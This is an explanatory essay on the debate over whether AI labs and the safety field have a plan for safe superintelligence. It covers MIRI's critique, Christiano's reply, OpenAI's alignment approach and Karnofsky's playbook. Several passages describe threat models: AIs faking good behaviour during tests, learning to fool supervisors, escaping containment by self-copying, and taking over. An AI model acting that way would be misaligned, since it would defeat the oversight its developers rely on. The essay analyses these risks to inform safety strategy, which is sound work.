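# The complaint that nobody has a plan for AI safety, and the case for distributed effort

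## What the complaint says and what would count as a plan

Since 2022, AI safety researchers and commentators have complained that nobody in the AI companies, the safety field or government has a coherent plan for reaching superintelligence safely. Others reply that nobody can foresee enough about the technology to write such a plan, and that the right response is to pursue many separate efforts and expand or drop them as evidence comes in.

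The companies at issue, which people in the field call labs, develop the most capable AI systems. They are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The safety field includes research teams inside those companies, nonprofit institutes, university groups, policy organisations and the foundations that fund much of the work, and nobody is in charge of it. Most of the argument has taken place in blog posts, company statements and forum threads, where people use the word "plan" loosely.

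### What the plan would be for

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as good as skilled people at most of them. A safeguard that works on AGI may fail on superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes AIs at the level of top human geniuses running inside guarded data centres. Other AIs watch everything they do, and the outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Alexander thinks careful people could contain such systems this way, but that the same measures would not contain a superintelligence. A company can therefore have a good plan for its next few models without having one for the models that come after them.

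Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot look up what a system is aiming at. Supervising a system is also harder when it is more able than the people supervising it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's bad moves.

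Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do the research needed to align more capable ones. Its appeal is scale, since a lab can run many copies of a capable model at once. Alexander points out the bootstrapping problem, which is that nobody yet knows whether the AIs doing the research are trustworthy, and they might produce work that looks right but isn't. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the much more pessimistic Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that checking research is far easier than producing it in virtually every field.

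### Four claims that pass as one

"Nobody has a plan" can mean that a particular lab has no written plan for superintelligence, that the safety field has no shared plan, or that governments have no plan. It can also mean that plans exist but would not work. People shift between these meanings, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim about labs is the easiest to check because it concerns documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covered eight companies in *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025). Its reviewers found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring that they could control or align AGI. They found no public plan from any of the eight that put numerical bounds on the risk of failure. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said in the institute's survey that it had no explicit strategy but was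 working on one.

The same reviewers list substantial written work by the three leading labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have policies that commit them to pausing if their safeguards fall short of a model's dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind has a long technical report built around two lines of defence, one meant to produce a well-behaved model and the other to limit the damage if the model misbehaves anyway. So the finding is much narrower than a claim that the companies have not thought about the problem. It also covers mainly what they have chosen to publish, and it concerns AGI, so a lab could pass the test and still have no plan for superintelligence.

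Even if every lab published an excellent plan tomorrow, the safety field might still have no shared one. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, found the field more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. People in the field even disagree about the goal. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sorts safety people into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post written in response, rejects that sorting as counterproductive and proposes another. People who cannot agree on a goal, or on how to describe their disagreement, do not have a common plan. Whether they need one is a separate question that 17 interviews cannot settle.

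There is less evidence that governments lack a plan. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, writes that the existing suggestions amount to regulating a little more, regulating a little less or reacting as things come up, and that none of them describes what AI going well would look like. This is a commentator's judgement, made without surveying what ministries have written, in an essay that recommends a rival proposal Alexander helped write. The charge could still be true, and the labs could not rebut it by publishing plans of their own. The proposal Alexander favours, for example, depends on the United States and China jointly tracking the world's AI chips, which no company could arrange.

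Saying that a lab has no plan is a different charge from saying that its plan would not work, and both cannot be true of the same lab at the same time. The second charge requires an argument about what is in the plan. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, made both charges in a 2022 post written on behalf of Yudkowsky and their colleague Nate Soares. They thought OpenAI had a plan, and they disagreed with it but were glad it had been published. Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan.

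Christiano holds a milder version of the complaint. He thinks that, as of 2022, no existing plan for aligning AI had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of iteration and modification. Someone can accept that and still side with the defenders of distributed effort, since they recommend iteration.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how much hangs on the word. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat Musk's idea of a "truth-seeking" AI as a plan, and they judge that it has already misfired. xAI had instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and to make antisemitic accusations. For Yudkowsky and Soares this confirms that nobody knows how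 to engineer exact desires into an AI. It is good evidence that xAI could not steer Grok reliably with written instructions, and weaker evidence about the training methods other labs use. The reviewers at the Future of Life Institute, meanwhile, looked at xAI and found no existential safety strategy at all, though they did find a risk management framework with some numerical thresholds. One group of critics faults xAI's plan and another reports that it hasn't got one.

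### Plan, roadmap, playbook, portfolio

Four words describe most of what people in this dispute have written or asked for. Suppose a household has a damp basement and isn't sure where the water comes from.

| Word | Meaning | What the household has |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A stated goal, a set of steps meant to be sufficient for it, and the assumptions on which the steps rest | "Dry by winter. Dig out the north wall, seal it and lay a drain. We assume the water comes through that wall." |
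| Roadmap | A looser list of the main problems and candidate solutions, with details to follow | "Find where the water gets in, stop it, dry the walls," with two or three possible fixes pencilled beside each |
| Playbook | A set of measures, each useful even if the others fail | Clear the gutters, run a dehumidifier, lift the boxes onto shelves |
| Portfolio | A spread of research bets, chosen so that some pay off under each of several assumptions about how hard the problem is | Some money for testing a vent, in case this is only condensation; some for tracing a leaking pipe; some for a survey, in case the groundwater is too high to keep the room |

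Someone who offers the plan, unlike someone who offers the playbook, asserts that the steps will be enough if they all succeed. That makes a plan easy to attack. A neighbour who knows about a cracked pipe on the south side can point to the sentence that is wrong. The neighbour would find little to object to in the playbook, since clearing the gutters does no harm, but a household using the playbook can't tell whether it has done enough.

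The Future of Life Institute was looking for plans in this sense. Its reviewers wanted an explanation of how a company will *ensure* control or alignment, which a research agenda does not provide, however long it is. Google DeepMind's technical report is closer to a roadmap. Anthropic calls its approach a portfolio, which includes research for the cases where alignment turns out to be easy, hard or impossible.

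A plan doesn't have to be rigid. In his post, Rob Bensinger asked the labs for plans that could branch wherever they expected to learn something important, and he said nobody should expect everything to go as planned. People on both sides of the dispute would therefore be willing to change course.

The other side defends distributed effort, which is work by many people and organisations who choose their own projects without a shared overall plan. Each of them may still have a careful plan of its own.

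### Strategy without a plan

Management scholars met a similar problem when they compared what companies had planned with what the companies went on to do. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, separated two meanings of "strategy". A deliberate strategy is one that people intend and then carry out. An emergent strategy is a pattern in an organisation's actions that nobody intended. A household might mend a gutter in March because it was dripping, replace a pipe in June because it burst, and regrade the flower bed in autumn because water was pooling there. After two years, the repairs form a recognisable strategy that nobody chose, which is to keep water away from the house instead of sealing the walls.

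Mintzberg and Waters treated these as the ends of a continuum and placed real strategies along it. One of their intermediate types is the umbrella strategy, in which leaders set limits and let others decide what to do within them. Anthropic also belongs somewhere in the middle. It set a general direction in 2023, described its research plans as short-term bets that it was prepared to change, and quoted the old saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless".

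The distinction helps the defenders of distributed effort up to a point. A critic who finds no planning document would also have to look at what the organisation does before concluding that it has no strategy. But a pattern of action can emerge and still be a bad strategy. Mintzberg, in *Learning Strategy*, compares emergent strategies to weeds, which grow in a garden without the care that hothouse tomatoes need. What grows this way isn't necessarily what the gardener would want.

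They also form in response to trouble that people notice, as when the household fixed its leaks. Christiano, who doesn't much favor master plans, worries that this may not work for AI. He argues that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force anyone to solve it until it is too late.

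### Choosing without a forecast

The other borrowed idea, deep uncertainty, comes from policy analysis. *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, uses the term for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Ordinary risk is milder because the odds are known, as in roulette.

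Some invented figures for the basement show how to choose when people can't agree on the odds. Sealing the north wall leaves no damage if the water comes through that wall and £10,000 of damage if it doesn't. A pump leaves £2,000 of damage wherever the water comes from. Someone who is 90 per cent sure the water comes through the wall expects to lose £1,000 by sealing it, and should seal it. The break-even point is 80 per cent. Suppose one partner says 90 per cent and the other says 40, and no evidence would move either of them. The first expects the pump to leave £1,000 more damage than sealing, while the second expects sealing to leave £4,000 more than the pump. The pump is not the best choice if the water comes through the wall, but it is never a disaster, and the partners can agree on it without first agreeing on the odds.

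Robust decision making is the formal version of this approach. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes how analysts run candidate strategies through a very large number of scenarios and use what they learn to improve the strategies. They aim for satisfactory results in as many scenarios as possible, even if that means giving up the best result in the most likely one. Lempert (2019) adds in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast.

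AI seems to be a case of deep uncertainty. Experts disagree on basic questions, and Anthropic has said that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. This uncertainty favours a range of measures over a bet on a single forecast. But it doesn't remove the need for written plans, because robust decision making is a kind of planning in which analysts write down each strategy and find the futures in which it fails. A lab that has not done this work cannot use the method to justify its approach.

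The method also does not guarantee a tolerable option for every future. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Safety techniques that would be enough in easier scenarios would not prevent a catastrophe in this one. At best, their failure would help warn people. Anthropic adds that this scenario might look like the optimistic one until somebody builds a very powerful system.

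## 2022: MIRI charges that the leading labs have no plan

MIRI had been working on alignment for longer than any of the labs it criticised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, had spent about twenty years on the problem by 2022, and Nate Soares was its executive director. Both had come to expect that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with the methods then in use. In June 2022 Yudkowsky argued that the world had no plan for avoiding this. In December he and Soares, with Rob Bensinger writing for them, directed the complaint at particular labs.

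### Why Yudkowsky thinks survivors plan

Yudkowsky's June essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, and the last two concern planning. He writes that a world likely to survive would have had a plan decades earlier, and that it would be written down and not secret. He also writes that all the proposals he had seen had holes so large that he could point to them at once.

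He also describes how people in such a world behave. Those in charge look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics. Someone who raises a problem that might kill everyone gets either a plan to deal with it or a reason why it won't arise. In our world, he says, they are told to wait for experimental evidence. Yudkowsky expects many of these better worlds to die anyway, so he doesn't claim that a plan guarantees survival. He treats the lack of one as a sign that nobody has taken responsibility for the whole problem.

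The argument depends above all on Yudkowsky's claim that nobody will be able to correct the first serious failure. He thinks a lab will at some point run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its alignment is faulty, and that anything people learn from that mistake will come too late to use. He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries.

Forethought is especially valuable when the first failure is fatal. Suppose a lab has ten untested alignment methods and exactly one of them works. If the lab can survive its failures, it can try each method in turn until it finds the right one, with no foresight. If the first failure is fatal and the lab picks blindly, its chance is one in ten. Ruling out eight of the bad methods beforehand, by reasoning or by tests on weaker systems, would raise that to one in two.

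Yudkowsky doubts that tests on weaker systems will rule out enough problems. An AI has no real chance to overpower its developers until it is strong enough to succeed, so a lab can't watch what it does with that chance and then adjust the training. An AI might also learn to behave well during tests in order to deceive the people running them.

Yudkowsky also argued that time was limited, because he estimated that five other developers would be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one could. A careful lab that stopped, or that built only weak and harmless systems, would not keep the next developer from building a dangerous one. A full plan therefore has to cover the "deployment problem" of how to stop anyone in the world from deploying dangerous AI once safe methods exist. Yudkowsky thought this would take a "pivotal act", a single very large intervention that uses a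 powerful AI to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one.

If these premises are right, somebody should do a lot of thinking in advance. It is less clear that the thinking has to produce one written plan, and nobody can check the claim against other worlds. That August, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collected anonymous views on Yudkowsky's list from eight members of the team. The point about plans was among those they disagreed with most. One wrote that either a plan existed already or many surviving worlds don't have one. But every comment they left on the point about the first critical try was some form of "mostly agree", though two respondents called the point misleading.

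So it seems people could accept Yudkowsky's main premise and reject his conclusion. This may be partly because the team also rejected the pivotal act. They agreed that the period of danger has to end somehow, but they didn't think a few people would end it in one act. A gradual effort by labs, governments and researchers needs a master plan less than a single decisive operation does. Eight employees of one lab are a small sample, and they had an interest in the answer.

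### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano had answered Yudkowsky within weeks. He knew how a lab does this work, having run OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that he doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense. He also doubts that Yudkowsky has an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in practice. He gives no examples and warns that he is mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them, so support for this one has to come from his other points.

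The most important of those is a distinction between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, and the claim that they can learn little before it, which he denies. He accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from the first to the second. He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and standards for interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model) that they can't yet meet. They can also study AIs that fake good behaviour before any such AI is dangerous. In the invented case above, Christiano expects tests to eliminate many of the ten methods. Yudkowsky never denied that people can learn something from weaker systems, so the two disagree about how much. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was still making a version of Christiano's argument to Robert Wiblin in December 2025.

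Companies may be able to experiment and still not act on the results. Christiano thinks that nothing forces them to solve alignment in time, and that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. If he is right, the most serious gap is in planning for how companies will behave. They would need to work out how they will notice that alignment isn't working and what they will do about it, and they can't do either just by expanding their research.

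Christiano also sees no need for a pivotal act. Aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. No single contribution has to be decisive. He calls hopes for alignment "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several could be enough. He thinks much of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the problem is easier than his own research assumes.

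He concedes that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, it would be better to have a clearer plan further in advance, one that at least looks workable on paper, though people would still have to adapt it. His disagreement with Yudkowsky about planning is therefore largely about how likely that case is. He agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody should pick one hopeful assumption and act as if it were true. He advises people who think the situation is hopeless to improve the odds in general and be ready for lucky breaks, which is hard to do after committing to one route.

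### Soares on the part that plans leave out

In July Soares made a different complaint. He thought plenty of people had proposals, but that nearly all the proposals avoided the main difficulty. His *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* goes through about a dozen of them.

*A central AI alignment problem* describes the difficulty he had in mind, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to carry over to all kinds of situations unlike its training, but its alignment will not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have children, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough. A lab could therefore train an AI that behaves well in every test and still lose control of its aims just when they start to matter.

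Soares asked whether each proposal would still work after the turn. One idea was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agreed that truthfulness would be useful, but he thought the idea didn't explain how a lab would keep an AI truthful after the turn, when nobody knows how to keep one aimed at anything. Another idea was to train a second system to read out the first one's knowledge. Soares thought the first system's concepts might suddenly become unreadable to the second. If the second system improved fast enough to keep up, it would also go through the turn, and the lab would have to worry about its honesty as well.

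He did endorse interpretability research, although he thought most of it aimed too low. He also said that sufficiently good global coordination would be a way to win, but that the world was nowhere near it. He praised John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions", the hypothesis that concepts have an objective structure that would let people understand even an alien mind's concepts. He doubted the hypothesis, but if true it would solve a large part of the problem, which was what he wanted from a proposal.

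Soares's criticisms depend on his forecast of a sharp left turn. One of the DeepMind respondents mostly disagreed with a related point on Yudkowsky's list because the sharp left turn did not seem that likely, and if it never happens, ignoring it is not a flaw in a proposal. Soares also wrote most of the exchanges as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers. He warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them, and he checked only a few of the dialogues with the people concerned. The piece is a good guide to what Soares thinks is missing, but it is less reliable on how the researchers would have defended their work.

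He compared the field to one with many contingency plans and nobody working on a Plan A, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed". Surprisingly for an advocate of planning, he didn't ask everyone to unite behind a Plan A. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas of the kind he admired, he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even if he doubted each agenda as much as he doubted Wentworth's.

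The arithmetic supports him, provided the agendas are uncorrelated. If each has a 3 per cent chance of success, five independent agendas give about a 14 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred give about 95 per cent. If all hundred depend on the same assumption and it is false, they all fail. Soares thought the field was close to this case, because most of its work assumed that the sharp left turn would not happen. A defender of distributed effort could accept this objection, because it concerns how people had distributed their effort.

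### What OpenAI had written down

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. They wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would work for AIs of any ability, and that finding one was probably very difficult. Their goal was to build an AI just aligned and capable enough to make faster and better progress on alignment than people could, and they proposed three steps to get there.

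The first was to train models with human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an untuned model a hundred times larger. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT still failed at some simple instructions and was not always truthful. OpenAI didn't expect this method to be enough for AGI, because it relies on people being able to judge the work. Nobody can easily find every flaw in a large program, and a model might learn to tell its judges what they want to hear.

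The second step was to train models to help with the judging. OpenAI had a model write criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The criticisms helped even with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. The result is encouraging for the summaries OpenAI tested, but a person could still have found their flaws by reading carefully, so it is weaker evidence about work that no person could check unaided.

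The third step was to have AI systems do alignment research while people spent more and more of their time reviewing it. Each generation of systems would help align the next. Like Christiano, OpenAI thought reviewing research was much easier than producing it. It also thought the work needed only a narrow system with human-level skill in the relevant areas, which should be easier to align than a general one. This step became the mission of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023.

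OpenAI listed several ways the approach could fail. AI helpers might amplify small flaws in the judging. A sudden change in how AI works could make the lessons from InstructGPT useless. Most seriously, the weakest AI able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use before alignment was solved, in which case the third step could not start.

By the definition relevant to this dispute, OpenAI had most of a plan, with a goal, a sequence of steps and the main assumptions. It expected to revise the steps, and it had not said that they would be enough or what it would do if an assumption proved false. A reader who replied to MIRI's challenge that December emphasized this last gap. He wanted OpenAI to publish predictions that could show its assumptions to be wrong, and to set up a procedure that would force a change of course if they were. He also asked what OpenAI planned to do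 with an aligned AGI. He concluded that OpenAI had "just a meta-plan", which was to build an AI to make people smarter and then try again.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike answered that the modest goal was a strength, because the company only had to align one system that could make more progress than OpenAI's own researchers, rather than solve every alignment problem itself. That is a fair reply to the complaint that OpenAI had no final solution, but it leaves open what the company would do if the modest goal proved too hard.

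### The challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind

In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Rob Bensinger praised OpenAI for publishing its plan, though MIRI thought the plan was wrong. He then called on Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs.

His case for planning is much more modest than the one in *AGI Ruin*. Writing a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can see which ones conflict. When they learn something new, they can see which part of the plan it changes and update everything that depends on that part. Outsiders can compare the plans, and labs might start to compete over whose is the most sensible. None of these benefits depends on the first failure being fatal, so Christiano could accept them all while still believing that survivors muddle through.

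Besides allowing plans that branch, Bensinger said that labs could leave out sensitive parts. They might want to avoid giving away insights that would help others build more powerful AI, or putting people off a good but strange idea that is hard to explain in public. But he would not accept a plan to work out how to build AGI and then rely on being conscientious once it exists.

The reaction to OpenAI's document shows one of these benefits in practice. Because OpenAI had written down that its assistants should be easier to align than AGI, readers could criticize that claim, and within days several had done so at length. Leike thanked them and asked for more. The comments can't show whether this kind of criticism changes what a lab does.

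MIRI had much less evidence for Yudkowsky's impression that the other two labs had no plan. In a footnote, Bensinger said that he had not shown a draft to any of the labs and hoped he was completely wrong. In the same footnote, Soares guessed that people inside the two labs had various plans and pieces of plans, but that the organisations had not agreed on one. There was at least some sign of such thinking at DeepMind. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), posted by a researcher there about a week before the challenge, collected the alignment team's posts on those subjects. A team's opinions about plans are not an organisation's plan, but they make it hard to believe that nobody there was thinking about one.

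Bensinger also posted the challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several commenters thought he should have asked the labs first, because it would have been polite and might have worked better. One argued that MIRI's staff owed readers more care than an ordinary poster because they were well known, paid for this work, and taken seriously even when they were wrong. He also said he would be very surprised if the labs had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed document.

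Another commenter defended MIRI, arguing that having to check drafts with organisations would double or triple the work of writing about them, and that this expectation had already kept important criticism from being published. MIRI replied similarly that its staff were not afraid to contact DeepMind, but wanted other people to feel free to discuss labs, and MIRI itself, without asking permission. They preferred to state first impressions in public and let others correct them. MIRI said it would publicise any answer from Anthropic or DeepMind and edit the post, and that readers should think less of its judgement if it had been wrong.

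That is a reasonable defence of publishing without permission, but it doesn't explain why MIRI didn't ask the labs a question they could have answered in an email. The answer mattered because Yudkowsky's version and Soares's version call for different remedies. A lab with no plan has to start thinking about one, while a lab with six competing plans has to settle which to follow. MIRI's challenge covered both cases, but readers could not tell which, if either, applied to each lab.

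When a reader asked what MIRI's own plan was, MIRI replied that it didn't currently have one for solving alignment. It had committed fully to a set of research directions from 2017 to 2020, then concluded that they were moving too slowly. Its researchers now followed whatever paths they saw fit, and MIRI tried to make sure that any idea with even "a tiny scrap of hope" got funding, there or elsewhere. If one of these ideas came to look really promising, MIRI would drop everything else for it. MIRI said that a plan was crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, and that it wasn't one of them. For everyone else, it wanted a research community with a wide variety of speculative projects aimed at the core of the problem.

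## 2023: A playbook and a research portfolio in place of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety, sometimes heard people ask what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In June 2023 he answered in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that he didn't have one, and he argued that nobody needed one yet. That March, about three months after MIRI's challenge, Anthropic and DeepMind's alignment team had each described a strategy without committing to a fixed route.

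### When people need a plan

Karnofsky thinks a plan makes sense when doing nothing means almost certain failure and success requires several things that wouldn't otherwise happen. Someone who wants to start a company needs a plan, for example, because companies don't start by themselves. He thinks AI risk is different because the world has some chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it achieve very little. He therefore asks which efforts would improve the odds.

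Karnofsky looked for measures that help a little if they go fairly well, help a lot if they go very well, and remain useful if everyone neglects the others. People can try several and do more of whatever works. He had opinions about which measures most needed extra people, but thought most readers could reasonably choose by personal fit. This is also a defence of distributed effort, because nobody has to assign the work. He concluded that working on these measures was about as much of a plan as anyone needed "for the time being".

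The argument depends on how likely the world already is to avoid a takeover. If the chance is 20 per cent and a measure would raise it to 22, that measure is worth having whatever happens to the others. But if the chance is close to zero and will stay there until many things have gone right, the same measure may achieve nothing by itself. Yudkowsky pictures an S-shaped curve with the world at the flat bottom, where even a large improvement barely changes the odds. Karnofsky thinks the world is on the steep part, where every improvement makes a meaningful difference to them.

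### Surviving partly by luck

He had defended that view in *Success without dignity* (2023). The title is a reply to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity", the idea that people with almost no hope should at least put up a good fight. Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent even if the safety field stopped growing and produced no surprising insights.

He opens by arguing that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks an AI takeover is certain. A takeover is a fairly specific event, and his assumptions leave many outcomes possible, so certainty needs a strong argument. This reasoning works against certainty, but it is much less effective against someone who puts the chance of survival at 2 per cent.

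Karnofsky also sketched how luck might be enough. Developers first have to get AI of roughly human ability to behave safely, which he thought might be trivial or extremely hard. He found the methods of early 2023 fairly encouraging. Models learned mostly by predicting text, which could give them human-like concepts such as "do what the supervisor is hoping for". Developers then added a small amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The less of this training they do, the fewer chances a model has to learn that fooling its supervisors is rewarded. He guessed that this situation would get worse.

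Known precautions might also work, with luck. A company could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. It could also attack its own systems to find their faults, perhaps simply because it fears lawsuits.

Once safe human-level AIs exist, huge numbers of them can do safety research, but they can also help build more dangerous AI. Karnofsky replied that safety research doesn't have to keep up with that work for long. It might be enough to find a cheap alignment method that works on stronger systems, or to demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict controls.

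He knew of three main reasons for thinking this hopeless. AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone had aligned helpers, human-level ability might come with dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones heavily outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50 per cent likely. But if the three dangers were independent and each 40 per cent likely, the chance of escaping them all would be only about 22 per cent. That still fits his modest claim of more than 10 per cent.

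Karnofsky expected society to handle AI very badly, but he compared its precautions to a bednet full of holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria. He pointed out that most successful ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, look like a mess from close up. Because he chose his examples from among the successes, they show that a messy effort can work, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

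### The deployment problem

Making one's own AI safe does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Karnofsky had described this deployment problem in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), published in the same month as MIRI's challenge. A company on the verge of very powerful AI might cause a catastrophe by rushing, but if it waits, a less careful company might cause one instead. He compared this to a race across a minefield where one mine could kill all the runners. The dangers are also hard to detect, because a developer who punishes bad behaviour in training may only be teaching the AI to hide it.

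Karnofsky divided developers into the cautious and the incautious. He hoped the cautious ones would always have enough power together to contain the others. They would have to align their own systems and produce evidence of the danger that could persuade other people. They might also strike deals to slow the race, share safety methods widely while guarding their models, and support government monitoring of risky projects around the world. Once they had safe AI, they would need to use it quickly, for instance to find and patch security holes before hostile systems could exploit them.

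He did not expect the market to produce much of this. Companies have commercial reasons to keep out ordinary hackers, but not necessarily to withstand a determined state. Rivals who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. He found it nerve-racking that so many developers might skip safety work even if it added only about 10 per cent to the effort of building a powerful system.

The playbook fits this problem poorly because containment requires the cautious developers to be collectively stronger, and someone who picks a single measure by personal fit can't check whether that is true. Yudkowsky's answer was one decisive act, but Karnofsky thought things could go well without one, through an advantage that grows as aligned AIs help their owners suppress misaligned ones.

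### Four measures

The playbook has four parts, and Karnofsky described what a small and a large success would do in each.

If the first human-level systems are fairly easy to align, modest progress in alignment research could make the difference. Better ways of breaking hard tasks into checkable pieces, or of having AIs debate each other, would reduce how often deception is rewarded. One well-documented case of a model that seemed perfectly behaved while it looked for chances to misbehave could strengthen the argument for regulation. Research done now would also give automated researchers more to build on. A large success would be a method that works on systems far more capable than humans and is cheap enough for any lab to use, which Karnofsky didn't expect soon.

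For standards and monitoring, Karnofsky imagined a crude voluntary rule. If a model seems able to copy itself and keep running outside the lab without help, its developer may not release it or train a much larger one until outside testers have checked the security and the lab has publicly explained why it believes the model is aligned. Several labs sign up, and the rest begin to look odd for refusing. A lab could still hire a lenient auditor, or drop the rule and simply announce that it had. Karnofsky thought even this rule would make reckless development more troublesome for a lab, because it would bring bad publicity and upset staff. In his scenario of large success, governments copy the rule and hire the people who developed it. The United States might then enforce it abroad without a treaty, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare.

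One of Karnofsky's own footnotes raises a serious difficulty for standards. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas he drew on heavily, observed that restrictions can work well for ordinary technologies even when not everyone follows them. Campaigners cut the adoption of nuclear power and genetically modified crops by more than half, and the countries that carried on did not come to grow all the world's food. But the effective computing power available for AI grows at least fourfold each year, so a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources could create the same danger within two years. Shulman thought a rule that failed to stop an explosion in AI capabilities would give people perhaps 3 to 12 more months to find a better solution, which Karnofsky called reasonable. If this is right, standards help much less when alignment research is going badly, although each of the playbook's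 measures is supposed to help even if the others fail.

A successful, careful lab could pay for safety research, work out good practices for others to copy, and give safety-minded people experience and credibility. Karnofsky thought it need not speed up the race much if it released nothing more advanced than its rivals had. In the large success, the lab gains a lead of several months and spends it on automated alignment research, or on gathering evidence of danger if alignment proves too hard. This also depends on security, since a rival who stole the model could wipe out the lead.

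Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this might affect his views. The disclosure matters because Anthropic presents itself as this kind of lab. But he called helping a lab the trickiest of his measures and the one with the greatest potential for harm. Until AI becomes truly dangerous, a lab's leaders can say that they must move fast now to have influence later. He knew of no failsafe way to tell whether they deserved trust.

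His last measure was information security. He thought a handful of excellent specialists could make stealing a finished AI system difficult and unreliable, even for a state. He conceded that he had no real case for a large success, only a "somewhat far-fetched" one in which someone builds an environment secure enough to contain misaligned AIs well above human ability.

### What readers objected to

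Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, thought the playbook left out a way things could go wrong even if alignment succeeds. Aligned human-level AIs might be much better at making AI more powerful than at the alignment research, coordination and philosophy needed to keep the more powerful AI safe. He suggested research into making AIs better philosophers. Another commenter doubted that philosophy was the bottleneck, arguing that people mostly fight when they believe one side's gain must be the other's loss. Dai replied that Russia had given up profitable trade with Europe to invade Ukraine, which looked to him like a mistake about values.

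Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern. He had focused on misalignment because his readers did, and he thought adapted versions of the four measures could help. His earlier reply, that safety research needs only one decisive result, answers part of Dai's worry, but not the part about wisdom, where it is hard to say what a decisive result would be.

The commenter who had answered Dai argued for the playbook on the grounds that disasters short of extinction can act as warnings, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki arguably did for arms control. Such disasters are also bad for business. Uber's self-driving division never really recovered after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and the company sold it in 2020. If AI causes smaller disasters first, people can correct course without having foreseen the problem. Karnofsky accepted that companies had commercial reasons to reduce risk, but he worried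 that those reasons would run out while some danger remained.

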